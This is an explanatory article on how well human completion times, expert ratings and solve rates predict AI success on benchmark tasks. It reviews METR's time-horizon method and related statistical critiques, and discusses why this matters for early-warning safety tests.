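# Human task duration and expert difficulty ratings as predictors of AI task success

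## What it means for human difficulty to predict AI success

People who test artificial intelligence (AI) systems often measure how hard a task is for humans by timing a skilled person doing it, asking experts to rate it, or counting how many contestants solve it. They use the result to predict how well an AI system should do on the task and which tasks AI systems will manage next. This assumes that what is hard for people is also hard for AI. How far that holds depends on the difficulty measure, the kind of task, and what one wants to predict.

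Whether human difficulty predicts AI success matters particularly to safety testers, because a test that detects a dangerous ability only once it exists leaves no time to prepare. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from the AI company Google DeepMind, describes how developers choose thresholds of dangerous capability and run tests to learn when a system is approaching them. For earlier warning, *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) recommends testing for skills that an AI system would need to perform the dangerous act. If a skill is necessary, no system can perform the act before it has that skill. But as *Declare and Justify* (2024) points out, developers may mistake a skill for a prerequisite and then build a dangerous system without seeing any warning.

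A tester who cannot split a dangerous task into necessary parts has to use an easier task as the precursor. For example, AI success at a break-in that takes a human expert two hours could serve as a warning of success at one that takes twenty. That warning is only as reliable as the assumption that AI will manage the easier task first.

### Difficulty for people

The most direct measure of a task's difficulty for humans is human completion time, which is how long a person with the relevant skills takes to finish it. Researchers time such people as they work, and each timed attempt is called a baseline. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), a study from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, used more than 800 baselines totalling about 2,500 hours of work.

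Since this is expensive, other researchers ask experts to estimate the time. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) describes how annotators sorted the 500 real software problems in SWE-bench Verified into four bands by estimated time, from under 15 minutes to over four hours. Experts can also rate tasks as easy, medium or hard without estimating time.

A solve rate is the share of human contestants or test takers who solve a problem. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) took some of their solve rates from the United States medical licensing examination, where more than 300 medical students had tried each question. Hacking competitions also have a first-solve time, which is how long the first team took to solve a challenge. It depends on the fastest of many teams, so it can be far shorter than the time a typical competitor would need.

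Finally, experts can forecast the order in which AI will reach a list of milestones. These forecasts are human judgements but not strictly measures of human difficulty, since an expert may draw on knowledge of AI as well as on how hard each milestone looks.

These measures can disagree. Copying out a long list by hand takes hours, but hardly anyone fails at it. A riddle may take a minute for people who see the trick, while everyone else fails to solve it. The list is harder by completion time, even though more people succeed at it. Evidence that one measure predicts AI success therefore does not show that the others do.

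### Difficulty for AI systems

The simplest measure of AI performance on a task is the success rate. The tester runs the same system on the task several times and counts the successes, because a system that succeeds once may fail on the next attempt. Kwa and colleagues ran each system about eight times on each task. Even eight runs give only a rough estimate. A system that truly succeeds half the time will succeed between two and six times in 93% of sets of eight runs, so small differences between two tasks may be due to chance.

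When each system has tried a task only a few times, researchers can pool the results of many systems. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) derives the difficulty of 5,230 tasks from the successes and failures of 497 AI agents, each a language model plus the software through which it acts. The average agent tried each of its tasks only 1.2 times.

A common tool for this kind of pooling is item response theory, which comes from educational testing. It gives every test taker an ability and every question a difficulty, both on one scale, and assumes that the chance of a right answer depends on the distance between them. In the simplest version, the Rasch model,

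chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

If ability equals difficulty, the chance of a right answer is 50%. One unit more ability raises it to 73%, and one unit less lowers it to 27%. Statistical software estimates the abilities and difficulties that best explain the observed right and wrong answers. Li and colleagues fitted this model with 21 language models in place of students. Liu and colleagues used a version that also gives each task a discrimination value, which multiplies the difference between ability and difficulty. A higher value means the task separates strong systems from weak ones more sharply.

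If all the AI systems tested fail a task, the results show that the task is too hard for them but not by how much. Liu and colleagues left such tasks out of the hacking part of their study because the difficulty estimates would have been unreliable. Safety testers have the same problem when they want to estimate the difficulty of a dangerous task that no AI system can yet do. Until some system succeeds at it, they have to use some other guide, such as its difficulty for people.

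The tester would most like to predict the date when an AI system first solves the task. Even in hindsight, this date is a little arbitrary, because it depends on how often someone runs the test and whether the system has to succeed once or nearly every time.

### Three claims under one phrase

"Human difficulty predicts AI success" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them often passes as evidence for another.

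The weakest claim, the trend claim, is that at a given moment AI systems succeed less often on tasks that people find harder. This claim is about averages, so it can hold despite many exceptions. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) for AI agents that operate a computer, 76.3% of tasks with an estimated human time above two hours were hard for the agents, compared with 57.4% of tasks between 30 minutes and two hours and 44.4% of tasks below 30 minutes. But if one task is drawn at random from the longest group and another from the shortest, only the longer task is hard for the agents in about 42% of draws. Only the shorter one is hard in about 11%, and in the rest either both are hard or neither is.

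The curve claim is more specific. It is that success falls with human difficulty along a particular mathematical curve, which gives a success rate for a task of any given length. Researchers usually use logistic regression, because a straight line fitted to the success rates themselves would predict rates above 100% or below zero over a wide enough range of difficulty. Logistic regression fits a straight line to the log-odds, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure. A success rate of 50% means log-odds of zero, and 80% (odds of four to one) means log-odds of 1.39. Converted back into percentages, the line becomes an S-shaped curve that flattens near 100% and zero.

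AI success falls as human completion time rises, but the fall is steeper for some sets of tasks than for others, and a forecast that uses the wrong slope can be badly off. The success-duration slope is the fall in log-odds of success when human completion time rises tenfold. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) reports a slope of 0.27 for more than 6,000 text-based workplace tasks, and 1.08 for a refit of METR's software results. If AI succeeds at a task 60% of the time, its expected success on a task ten times longer is 53% with the shallower slope and 34% with the steeper one.

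An early-warning test needs the order claim, which is that AI systems master tasks over time in the order of their difficulty for people. Unlike the trend claim, which concerns only the average, the order claim concerns each pair of tasks, and testing many tasks at a single date cannot establish it. Mertens and colleagues found almost the same slope for frontier models of 2023–2024 as for those of 2025, with newer models doing better on short and long tasks by about the same amount in log-odds. If success on individual tasks also rises together, which does not follow from the averages, then the tasks will keep their current order, including any exceptions to the order of human difficulty.

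### Six invented tasks

A small example makes the difference between trend and order easier to see. The tasks and figures are invented.

| Task | Human completion time | AI success rate | Rank by human time | Rank by AI difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Correct the spelling in an email | 2 minutes | 95% | 1 | 1 |
| B. Drag items on a web page into a set layout | 5 minutes | 55% | 2 | 4 |
| C. Fix a small fault in a program | 20 minutes | 80% | 3 | 2 |
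| D. Plan a meeting around six people's changing diaries | 1 hour | 30% | 4 | 5 |
| E. Rewrite a program in another language | 4 hours | 60% | 5 | 3 |
| F. Find out why a website fails now and then | 12 hours | 10% | 6 | 6 |

Rank correlation is a number from −1 to 1 for how far two measures put the same tasks in the same order. The usual version, Spearman's, starts from the difference d between the two ranks of each task. Here the differences are 0, 2, 1, 1, 2 and 0, and their squares add up to 10. For n tasks,

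rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

which comes to 1 − 60/210, or 0.71. Most people would call that a strong relationship. But six tasks make 15 pairs, and three of the pairs are difficulty inversions, in which AI does better at the task that takes people longer: C against B, E against B, and E against D.

R² is the share of the variation in one quantity that a line or curve fitted on another quantity accounts for. Human times range from minutes to days, so researchers normally fit against the logarithm of time, which makes the step from two minutes to twenty as large as the step from one hour to ten. For these six tasks, the best-fitting straight line falls by about 24 percentage points for every tenfold increase in time, and its R² is 0.58. The other 42% of the variation in success reflects chance or something other than length.

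Suppose AI improves so that its log-odds of success on every task rise by one unit a year, and that a task counts as mastered at 80% success. AI has already mastered A and C. It masters E after 12 months, B after 14, D after about 27, and F after about 43. The rank correlation stays at 0.71 throughout, so the trend claim remains true. But a tester who had picked the one-hour task D as a warning for the four-hour task E would get that warning 15 months after AI had mastered E.

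In larger sets of tasks, too, human difficulty and AI difficulty can be strongly correlated and still rank some pairs of tasks in opposite orders. If the two measures jointly follow a bell curve and have a Pearson correlation of r, the share of these inverted pairs is arccos(r)/π. A correlation of 0.9, or an R² of 0.81, leaves about one pair in seven inverted. Liu and colleagues report the same R² between AI difficulty and the logarithm of human time on METR's tasks, but those tasks do not follow a neat bell curve, so the share there may differ. Most inversions occur between tasks of similar human difficulty, so the size of the gap in human difficulty matters a lot for an early-warning test.

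### Averages and single tasks

Published R² values for these relationships are sometimes much higher than 0.58, which can be partly because researchers average tasks into groups before computing R². Grouping the six tasks by length into three pairs (A with B, C with D, and E with F) gives average success rates of 75%, 55% and 35%. These averages lie almost exactly on a straight line, so R² rises from 0.58 to 1.00.

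The line through the averages fits perfectly because, within each group, a task on which AI does better than its length suggests cancels out one on which AI does worse, leaving only length to separate the groups. For individual tasks, the line gives 51% for task D and 39% for task E, but the real figures are 30% and 60%. Anyone who used it to decide which of the two AI would master first would choose wrongly.

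The same thing happens in real data. Mertens and colleagues had experienced workers judge whether an AI system's answer to a workplace task was usable without edits. When they sorted the tasks into 10 groups by how long they take a person, duration accounted for 91% of the variation in the groups' average success. When they sorted them more finely, into 82 non-empty groups, it accounted for 37%. The fitted line was nearly the same in both cases, with success falling five or six percentage points for each tenfold increase in duration. For single judgements, the corresponding statistic, a pseudo-R², was 0.005. It is not strictly comparable, because it measures how much a logistic curve improves on giving every task the same chance of success, and it tends to be low for any yes-or-no outcome. Some of the scatter must also come from disagreement between raters. Even so, a task's duration would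 have been almost no help in predicting whether a particular answer would pass.

Inferring individual relationships from group averages is a mistake statisticians call the ecological fallacy, and it can be much more extreme than this. *How group structure impacts the numbers at risk for coronary artery disease* compares a genetic risk score with a clinical one. The correlation between the two scores was 0.009 across 263,087 people, but 0.39 across the averages of the 21 centres that assessed them.

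Averaging over AI systems can also raise the measured correlation between human difficulty and AI success. Kwa and colleagues found an R² of roughly 0.8 between the logarithm of human time and the average success of all the models they tested on each task. A tester is usually concerned with one system, and averaging removes that system's particular strengths and weaknesses, along with other variation.

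## How human completion time is measured and estimated

The measured human completion time for a task can vary greatly depending on whom researchers hire, what those people already know and how the researchers count failed attempts. This section starts with METR's procedure because later studies reuse its times.

### Timing people at work

Kwa and colleagues took 97 of their 170 tasks from HCAST, a set of problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity that take people between one minute and 30 hours. METR hired professionals to attempt these tasks in the same computer environment as the AI agents. The professionals had an average of about five years' relevant experience, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR recorded their screens to prevent cheating, and paid them bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than the others.

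A task's human completion time is the geometric mean of the durations of the successful attempts, which for n attempts is the nth root of the product of their durations. One very slow attempt raises the geometric mean less than it raises the arithmetic mean. Kwa and colleagues also found that the geometric mean predicts AI success better.

Sixty-six of METR's shortest tasks are single steps that take at most 30 seconds, such as choosing which of four files probably contains a password. METR staff did these in a web app that stopped timing as soon as they answered. The seven tasks in RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems, all count as eight hours because that is how long people had. METR scored people's results after about eight hours, and an AI system passes if it reaches their average score. For 21 HCAST tasks without a successful baseline, researchers estimated the time,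 partly from informal test runs and partly from similar tasks.

Recorded completion times for HCAST tasks also include time that has little to do with how hard the task is. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 baselines and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

### Failed attempts and averages

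METR leaves failed baselines out of its time estimates, which matters a lot because only 286 of the 558 baselines on HCAST and RE-Bench succeeded. In an invented example, four contractors try a task. Two finish, after 1.5 and 6 hours, and two give up, after 5 and 8 hours. METR would take the geometric mean of the two successful times, √(1.5 × 6) = 3 hours. Their arithmetic mean is 3.75 hours, which is 25% more. If the two failures were counted as successes at the time the contractors stopped, the geometric mean of all four attempts would be 4.4 hours. Even that is too low, because the two who gave up would have needed longer to finish.

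In the real data, too, using the arithmetic mean would raise the averages by about 25%, according to a later METR note by one of the study's main authors. If every task became 25% longer, the order of the tasks and the success-duration slope would not change. METR's rule of leaving out failed attempts distorts the results more, because it affects some tasks more than others. Fewer than half of the attempts at longer tasks tend to succeed, so the rule probably shortens the estimated times for those tasks the most and makes the gap between short and long tasks look smaller than it is.

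Kwa and colleagues made this choice because many contractors failed for lack of the right expertise or gave up for unclear reasons, and because the payment scheme gave contractors an incentive to guess quickly and move on to a task where they expected to earn more. When scored in the same way as AI systems, the contractors succeeded half the time at tasks of about 1.5 hours, although METR was paying them for up to eight hours. Kwa and colleagues think the 1.5-hour figure is artificially low.

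An alternative is survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. It would treat a failed five-hour attempt as evidence that the task takes more than five hours. METR acknowledges in its note that this would lengthen the measured times. But the standard methods assume that people give up for reasons unrelated to how much work they have left, which seems doubtful here.

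Completion times vary widely even among successful attempts at the same task. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that 80% of single baselines fall within a factor of about three of the task's true time. Averaging three successful attempts reduces this factor to about 1.8. If one task truly takes twice as long as another and each has a single baseline, the longer task will have the shorter recorded time in about a quarter of cases, assuming independent errors. If the true gap is tenfold, this happens in about 2% of cases.

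METR's main result, the growth of AI abilities over the years, is much less sensitive to noise in the human times than the order of individual tasks is. METR's tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length, so an error of a factor of three on one task hardly changes the overall trend. But the same error can easily reverse the order of two tasks of similar length, and some apparent difficulty inversions must be errors in the human times.

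### How much the person already knows

People who know a project well can finish a task much faster than equally skilled people who have never seen it. Kwa and colleagues tested this with five real issues (requests for fixes or changes) from one of METR's own software projects, one of which they split in two. They recorded how long the project's maintainers took, hired contractors to do the same work, and ran three AI models on it. The maintainers then graded the solutions from 0 to 1, where 0.25 means that the solution needed minor changes before they could accept it and 0.75 means that it was acceptable with small blemishes. Contractor times exist for four of the resulting six tasks:

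| Issue | Maintainer time | Contractor time | GPT-4o's average score | Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average score | o1's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| 8 | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 (second part) | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 0 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 11 | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. On issue 8, the contractor's solution scored only 0.25, so the gap would have been larger if the contractor had finished the task properly.

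Maintainer times predicted the models' success poorly. Three of the issues each took a maintainer five minutes, and o1 did well on two of them, but the models failed all 30 runs on the third, issue 11, which required adding simple comments to ten files of code. Contractor times predicted success better. The best model on each issue did well on the two that took contractors 69 and 81 minutes, and every model did badly on the two that took 93 and 113 minutes.

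This is weak evidence because the difference between 81 and 93 minutes is far smaller than the usual variation between two people doing the same task. Kwa and colleagues claim only that the results are not inconsistent with contractor times. Contractors also struggled because they often did not know the project's tools, whereas the models knew the tools but had trouble with the wider context of a real codebase. Contractor time might therefore be a worse guide on a project with familiar tools and a complicated history.

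On *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page where it publishes new results, METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours. Someone who already knew the project would probably be faster. To compare the difficulty of two tasks, a tester mainly needs times from people with similar background knowledge. Otherwise, a job that took a maintainer 20 minutes looks easier than one that took a contractor 40 minutes, even though the contractor might have needed two hours for the first job.

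### Expert estimates against the clock

Background knowledge also complicates expert estimates. The annotators who sorted the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified into time bands estimated how long each would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code. Kwa and colleagues converted each band to a single time, the geometric mean of its two ends. This gave 3.9 minutes for the band under 15 minutes and 120 minutes for the band from one to four hours.

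They then had contractors try six of the problems. Four came from the shortest band and took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, so only one took the contractors under 15 minutes. The geometric mean of these four times is 32.9 minutes, more than eight times the assumed figure. The two problems from the one-to-four-hour band took between two and three hours each, averaging 131.6 minutes, close to the assumed 120. Part of the gap in the shortest band may exist because the annotators assumed a few hours of preparation that the contractors did not have. The same time spent learning the code adds proportionally far more to a five-minute fix than to a two-hour one.

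An error at only one end of the scale changes how fast AI seems to improve. METR measures improvement with the 50% time horizon, the human completion time at which a system's fitted success rate is one half. If a weak system's horizon were at the typical problem in the shortest band and a later system's were at the typical problem in the one-to-four-hour band, the horizon would have grown from 3.9 to 120 minutes by the annotators' estimates, or almost five doublings. By the contractors' times, it would have grown from 32.9 to 131.6 minutes, or two doublings. Progress would therefore look about two and a half times as fast with the estimates as with the contractors' times.

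The horizons that Kwa and colleagues calculated differ in this way. On METR's own tasks, the horizon rose from 6.4 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus to 39 minutes for OpenAI's o1, about a sixfold increase. On SWE-bench Verified, it rose from 0.8 to 51 minutes, about a 60-fold increase. For models of that period, the horizon doubled about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified and every 143 days on METR's tasks. Kwa and colleagues suggest that underestimated times for the short problems may explain the difference, but six timed problems are too few to confirm this, and the two sets of tasks differ in other ways.

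### Missing baselines for long tasks

Researchers most often have to estimate completion times for long tasks, because these cost the most to time and people fail at them most often. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR enlarged its collection to 228 tasks and more than doubled the number that take eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. Only 5 of the 31 had timed baselines, compared with 6 of the 14 before, and the rest have estimated times.

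METR checked its estimates on tasks for which it later obtained successful baselines, and 80% were within a factor of four of the true time. A task listed at 16 hours could therefore plausibly take four. There is also reason to expect the longest listed times to be too long, because the highest of a set of noisy measurements tend to be those with upward errors. Kwa and colleagues expected the times for long tasks with baselines to be too short, because they left out failed attempts. Both could be true, since most of the longest tasks have no baselines.

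Errors in task length hardly matter for older models, which fail nearly all the long tasks anyway. A strong model's horizon, however, depends heavily on the tasks near the limit of its ability. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, at about 12 hours. To estimate how much errors in task length might have inflated this figure, METR added more noise to the lengths, measured how much the horizon moved, and extrapolated back to zero noise, which gave about 7 hours 40 minutes. The method is rough, and METR cannot rule out a true reduction of anywhere from zero to 60% for the strongest models. As a simpler check, METR counted every task longer than eight hours as eight hours, which lowered the horizons of recent models by only 10–15%.

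METR's published confidence intervals do not include this uncertainty, although they are already wide. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 is 5 hours 20 minutes, with an interval from just under three hours to just over twelve. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it warned on its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. One of METR's researchers has pointed out that if the time estimates for long tasks are consistently too high or too low, the measured speed of recent AI progress will also be wrong.

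### Estimating human time from AI results

Liu and colleagues try to do without new baselines altogether. With their method, BRIDGE, they estimate how long a task takes people from how well AI systems do on it. They first fit an item response model to the results of many AI systems on METR's tasks and several other benchmarks, which gives each task a difficulty for AI. For METR's tasks, which have human times, they then fit a straight line:

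log(human time) = slope × AI difficulty + intercept

Each extra unit of AI difficulty corresponds to about 2.26 times as much human time. When nobody has timed a task, its human completion time is estimated from its AI difficulty using this ratio. For example, a task three units harder than a ten-minute one would be estimated to take just under two hours.

On SWE-bench Verified, the typical estimate rises from each time band to the next, as it should. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, 92.3% of the estimates lie between half and twice the first-solve time, and the R² is 0.45. These figures cover only challenges that at least one model solved. The high share of close estimates and the modest R² together suggest that the solved challenges cover a fairly narrow range of times. If so, guessing the same time for every challenge would often have been close too. Some of the agreement may also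 be luck, because a first-solve time comes from the fastest team, while METR's times are averages across contractors.

Liu and colleagues also asked two language models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, to estimate human times from the task descriptions. The models ranked the hacking challenges in roughly the right order but consistently overestimated the times. On SWE-bench Verified, their estimates fell in too narrow a range, which made long and short problems hard to tell apart.

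Using BRIDGE, Liu and colleagues find that the horizon of the best models doubles about every six months. They present this as independent support for METR's trend, but it is only partly independent because BRIDGE uses METR's human times to convert AI difficulty into minutes.

Using BRIDGE's times to test whether human time predicts AI success creates a more serious circularity. BRIDGE derives those times from AI success, so the two are bound to agree. In the invented example from the previous section, AI does slightly better at a four-hour program rewrite than at a five-minute web page task. BRIDGE would therefore assign the web page task the longer human time, even though a person would still need only five minutes for it, and the difficulty inversion would disappear from the data.

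Estimating human completion times from one group of AI systems and testing the estimates on another can show that the same tasks are hard for both groups, but not how long those tasks take people. BRIDGE can give a rough idea of how much human work a benchmark contains if people and AI find the same tasks hard in that field. Checking whether they do still requires timing people.

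## How well human time predicts success on METR's software tasks

METR's software tasks are the best data for checking how well human time predicts AI success, because METR timed people on most of the tasks and has run more than two dozen AI systems on them. Across the full range, from one-second questions to 30-hour projects, human time predicts AI success very well. It is a much weaker predictor among tasks that take people more than a minute, and a poor one among tasks that take 2 to 30 minutes.

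### The three sets of tasks

Kwa and colleagues drew their 170 tasks from three sets, HCAST, RE-Bench and SWAA, whose tasks differ in kind as well as in length. One nine-minute HCAST task is to fix a fault in the input files of a molecular simulation. Another, which takes 56 minutes, is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. The RE-Bench tasks are more open-ended. One is to make a training script run faster without changing what it does. SWAA (software atomic actions) consists of 66 single-step questions, such as which of four files is a shell script.

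METR wrote the SWAA questions because the earliest models failed all the longer tasks, so their time horizons couldn't be measured. It finished 71 questions before running any model, to avoid favouring questions that happened to suit the models. It then dropped five that more than one person had failed.

These are the average success rates of seven of the models. All are from OpenAI except Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is from Anthropic.

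| Model | SWAA (1–30 seconds) | HCAST (1 minute–30 hours) | RE-Bench (8 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 40% | counted as 0% | counted as 0% |
| GPT-3 | 65% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 95% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-4 (first version) | 98% | 23% | 0% |
| o1 | 100% | 54% | 7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 58% | 4% |
| o3 | no result | 65% | 40% |

GPT-3.5 almost always succeeds on SWAA and almost always fails on HCAST. Most SWAA questions take 2 to 15 seconds and most HCAST tasks take over four minutes, so much of the decline occurs between these lengths, where METR has few tasks. SWAA questions also need only one answer, while HCAST tasks usually need a series of computer commands, each depending on the result of the last. Some of the difference in success may therefore come from the type of task rather than its length.

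### The time-horizon model

To turn these results into a time horizon, Kwa and colleagues fit a curve to each AI system separately:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the system's probability of success at a task, t is the task's human completion time, h is the system's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply its success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), turns log-odds into a probability. If a task takes people exactly as long as the system's horizon, the two logarithms cancel and p is σ(0), or 50%.

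METR converts every result into a pass or a fail, then uses logistic regression to find the curve's h and β values that best fit those results. Some tasks are nearly the same, such as making a small crossword and making a larger one, so METR groups them into families and gives each task in a family of n a weight of 1/√n. A family of four tasks therefore counts as much as two unrelated tasks.

The formula looks like item response theory, but the difficulty of each task comes from a different place. In the standard two-parameter version,

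p = σ(discrimination × (ability − difficulty))

and the software works out each task's difficulty from which AI systems solve it. METR instead sets the difficulty equal to the logarithm of human time. If two tasks each take people an hour, METR's model gives an AI system the same chance at both, even if every system solves one and fails the other. An item response model would simply give the second task a higher difficulty. METR's version can therefore fit badly, which makes it a real test of human time.

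METR's model also estimates one steepness per AI system, whereas the standard model estimates one per task. With 170 tasks and only 16 AI systems, METR's model has far fewer values to estimate. Because METR fits each system separately, adding a new one does not change the time horizons of the others.

### A worked example

Kwa and colleagues found that a model's 80% horizon, the human time at which its fitted success rate is 80%, is four to six times shorter than its 50% horizon. Suppose it is five times shorter. The log-odds of 80% are 1.39 and the natural logarithm of 5 is 1.61, so β = 1.39 / 1.61 = 0.86. For a model with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes, the curve then gives these chances of success:

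| Human completion time | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 95% |
| 12 minutes | 80% |
| 15 minutes | 77% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 4 hours | 23% |
| 10 hours | 12% |
| 30 hours | 5% |

For a 15-minute task, for example, log h − log t is log 4, or 1.39. Multiplying by 0.86 gives log-odds of 1.19, or a 77% chance of success. A four-hour task has log-odds of −1.19, or a 23% chance.

In this example, a tenfold increase in human time lowers the log-odds of success by 1.98, nearly twice the success-duration slope of 1.08 that Mertens and colleagues reported for METR's results. The difference may come from pooling strong and weak models. A single curve fitted to all of them is flatter than each model's own curve because, for most task lengths, some models nearly always succeed while others nearly always fail.

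The curve is less reliable at its ends than in the middle. One of the study's main authors explains in a note for METR that a curve with only two adjustable values cannot fit the easy and hard tasks separately, so better results on long tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon. Suppose a new model solves more of the longest tasks than the one above, and the best fit becomes h = 75 minutes and β = 0.6. Its predicted success on ten-hour tasks rises from 12% to 22%, but its 80% horizon falls from 12 minutes to about 7, even if it is just as good at short tasks as the earlier model.

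A safety tester may care about an AI system that succeeds at something dangerous once in 20 attempts. In the table, a model with a one-hour horizon succeeds that often at 30-hour tasks. But this figure comes almost entirely from the assumed shape of the curve, since METR has very few tasks of that length. High reliability is also hard to measure. The note estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 varied tasks in each band of length, with faults in far fewer than 1% of them. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could succeed on more than 98% of them, and every 99% horizon would be zero.

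### How closely success follows human time

Kwa and colleagues averaged success over all the models and fitted a straight line against the logarithm of human time. The R² was 0.83, a very close fit compared with most attempts to predict task difficulty. Average success falls by about seven percentage points each time human time doubles.

The models also tend to succeed and fail at the same tasks. The correlation between two models' success rates across tasks averages about 0.73. This could be high simply because all the models do better on short tasks, so Kwa and colleagues also calculated how far each model's success rate on each task was above or below the rate its curve predicted from the task's length. The average correlation between models in these differences was 0.38. Some tasks are therefore easier or harder for most models than expected from their human times.

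Some of that 0.38 correlation may come from errors in the recorded human times. If a task is recorded as taking four hours but really takes two, most models will do better on it than expected, and their results will be correlated even if human time is otherwise a perfect predictor. Kwa and colleagues also divided excess success by the predicted success rate, which gives a lot of weight to surprising results on long tasks. If the predicted rate is 1%, a single success in eight runs counts as an excess of 1,150%. Still, the correlation suggests that older models' results on a task, along with how long it takes people, help predict whether a new model will solve it.

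Shared difficulty also affects the horizons. If METR's two-hour tasks are unusually easy for AI, the estimated horizon will be too long for every model whose horizon is near two hours. For this reason, Kwa and colleagues are more confident about how fast horizons grow than about the horizon of any one model.

For a single model and a single task, human time is much less informative than an R² of 0.83 suggests. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, on the page where it publishes new horizons. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR runs a model six times on each task. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on every one of these tasks, only about 3% of them would have six identical results. A 50% chance at a two-hour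 task therefore mostly reflects the tester's uncertainty about whether the model reliably succeeds or reliably fails at that task, which can't be determined from human time.

The fitted curve can also differ from a model's actual average success rate at a given task length. Critics of the study pointed out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of tasks between one and two hours long, although its estimated horizon was 59 minutes. Its failures on all six tasks between two and four hours long, most of them hacking challenges, lowered the whole curve.

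### Without the short tasks

Much of the close fit depends on the SWAA questions. In an online discussion of the study, one reader refitted the line to METR's published data without them, and R² fell from 0.83 to 0.51. The discussion also gives rank correlations of −0.903 and −0.710, almost certainly for the full and reduced sets respectively, since their squares, 0.82 and 0.50, nearly match the two R² values. R² was 0.48 within HCAST alone and 0.27 within SWAA alone. These calculations are informal, but anyone can repeat them with METR's data.

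Critics took the drop as a sign that human time explains little about the longer tasks, which are the ones people care about. One of METR's researchers replied that R² always falls when the range of task lengths narrows. If every task took 47 minutes, R² would be zero however strong the true relationship between human time and success was. METR had added the SWAA questions partly to widen the range.

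An R² of 0.83 means that human time accounts for 83% of the variation in success and leaves 17% unexplained. Halving the spread of the logarithms of human time, with the same slope and scatter around the line, would divide the explained part by four, from 83 to 20.75, and leave the unexplained part at 17. R² would then be 20.75 / (20.75 + 17), or about 0.55, which is close to the 0.51 that the reader found.

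The slope is a better test of the critics' claim than R². If human time mattered less among longer tasks, removing the short SWAA tasks should make the line flatter. Instead, it became slightly steeper: average success fell by 7.6 percentage points each time human time doubled, compared with 7.2 when SWAA was included. So the METR researcher is right that the lower R² does not show a weaker relationship.

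For choosing a precursor task, however, the lower correlation of 0.71 is more relevant, because AI's success on very easy tasks, such as picking out a shell script, doesn't help a tester decide whether a two-hour task will give warning of a 20-hour one. The bell-curve formula given earlier is only a rough guide for these data, but it implies that ranking tasks by human time would put about one pair in four in the wrong order at a correlation of 0.71, compared with one in seven at 0.91.

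### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

Fitting a straight line also means assuming that the relationship is equally strong at all task lengths. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's enlarged set of 228 tasks and the results of 26 AI systems.

They started from a version of METR's model in which all AI systems have the same β, because this predicts new results better than a separate β for each. They then replaced the logarithm of human time with a curve:

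log-odds of success = ability − β × f(log t)

The function f converts human time into difficulty for AI. It is a spline, a smooth curve made of short pieces joined together, so it can be steep in some places and flat in others. Nguyen and Fithian required only that difficulty never falls as human time rises, and that all 26 systems share the same curve. Each system's results therefore help determine the curve's shape. METR had already tried splines, but fitting a separate one for each system did not improve the predictions.

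Their second model adds item response theory. A task's difficulty is the value that f gives for its human time, plus one adjustment for its family and another for the task itself, so two one-hour tasks can differ in difficulty. The model also accounts for the tendency of repeated runs on the same task to give the same result. If runs were independent, the simpler model would predict all successes or all failures in about 60% of the sets of repeated runs, but the actual figure was 83%.

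In both models, the curve is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Equal ratios of human time therefore don't correspond to equal increases in difficulty for AI. In METR's model, going from 3 to 30 minutes adds exactly as much difficulty as going from 30 minutes to five hours, because both are tenfold increases. According to Nguyen and Fithian, the first increase adds much less difficulty than the second. When an AI model's time horizon rose from 4 to 15 minutes, its chances of success improved only slightly on tasks of any length.

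METR's three-minute and 30-minute tasks are on average about equally hard for AI, despite the tenfold difference in human time. A task within this flat stretch would therefore be a bad precursor to a longer one in the same stretch, because AI would probably not manage the shorter task much earlier.

Nguyen and Fithian do not identify a cause. The recorded human times may be unusually poor in this range, because on short tasks they include so much time spent on the instructions. If so, better timing might remove part of the flat stretch.

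### Testing the curve on new tasks

A flexible curve will always fit existing data at least as well as a straight line, so Nguyen and Fithian checked whether theirs also predicts results it was not fitted to. They divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group using models fitted to the other four. Keeping families together makes this a harder and more useful test, because the models have to predict success on new kinds of task, not just on variants of tasks they were fitted to.

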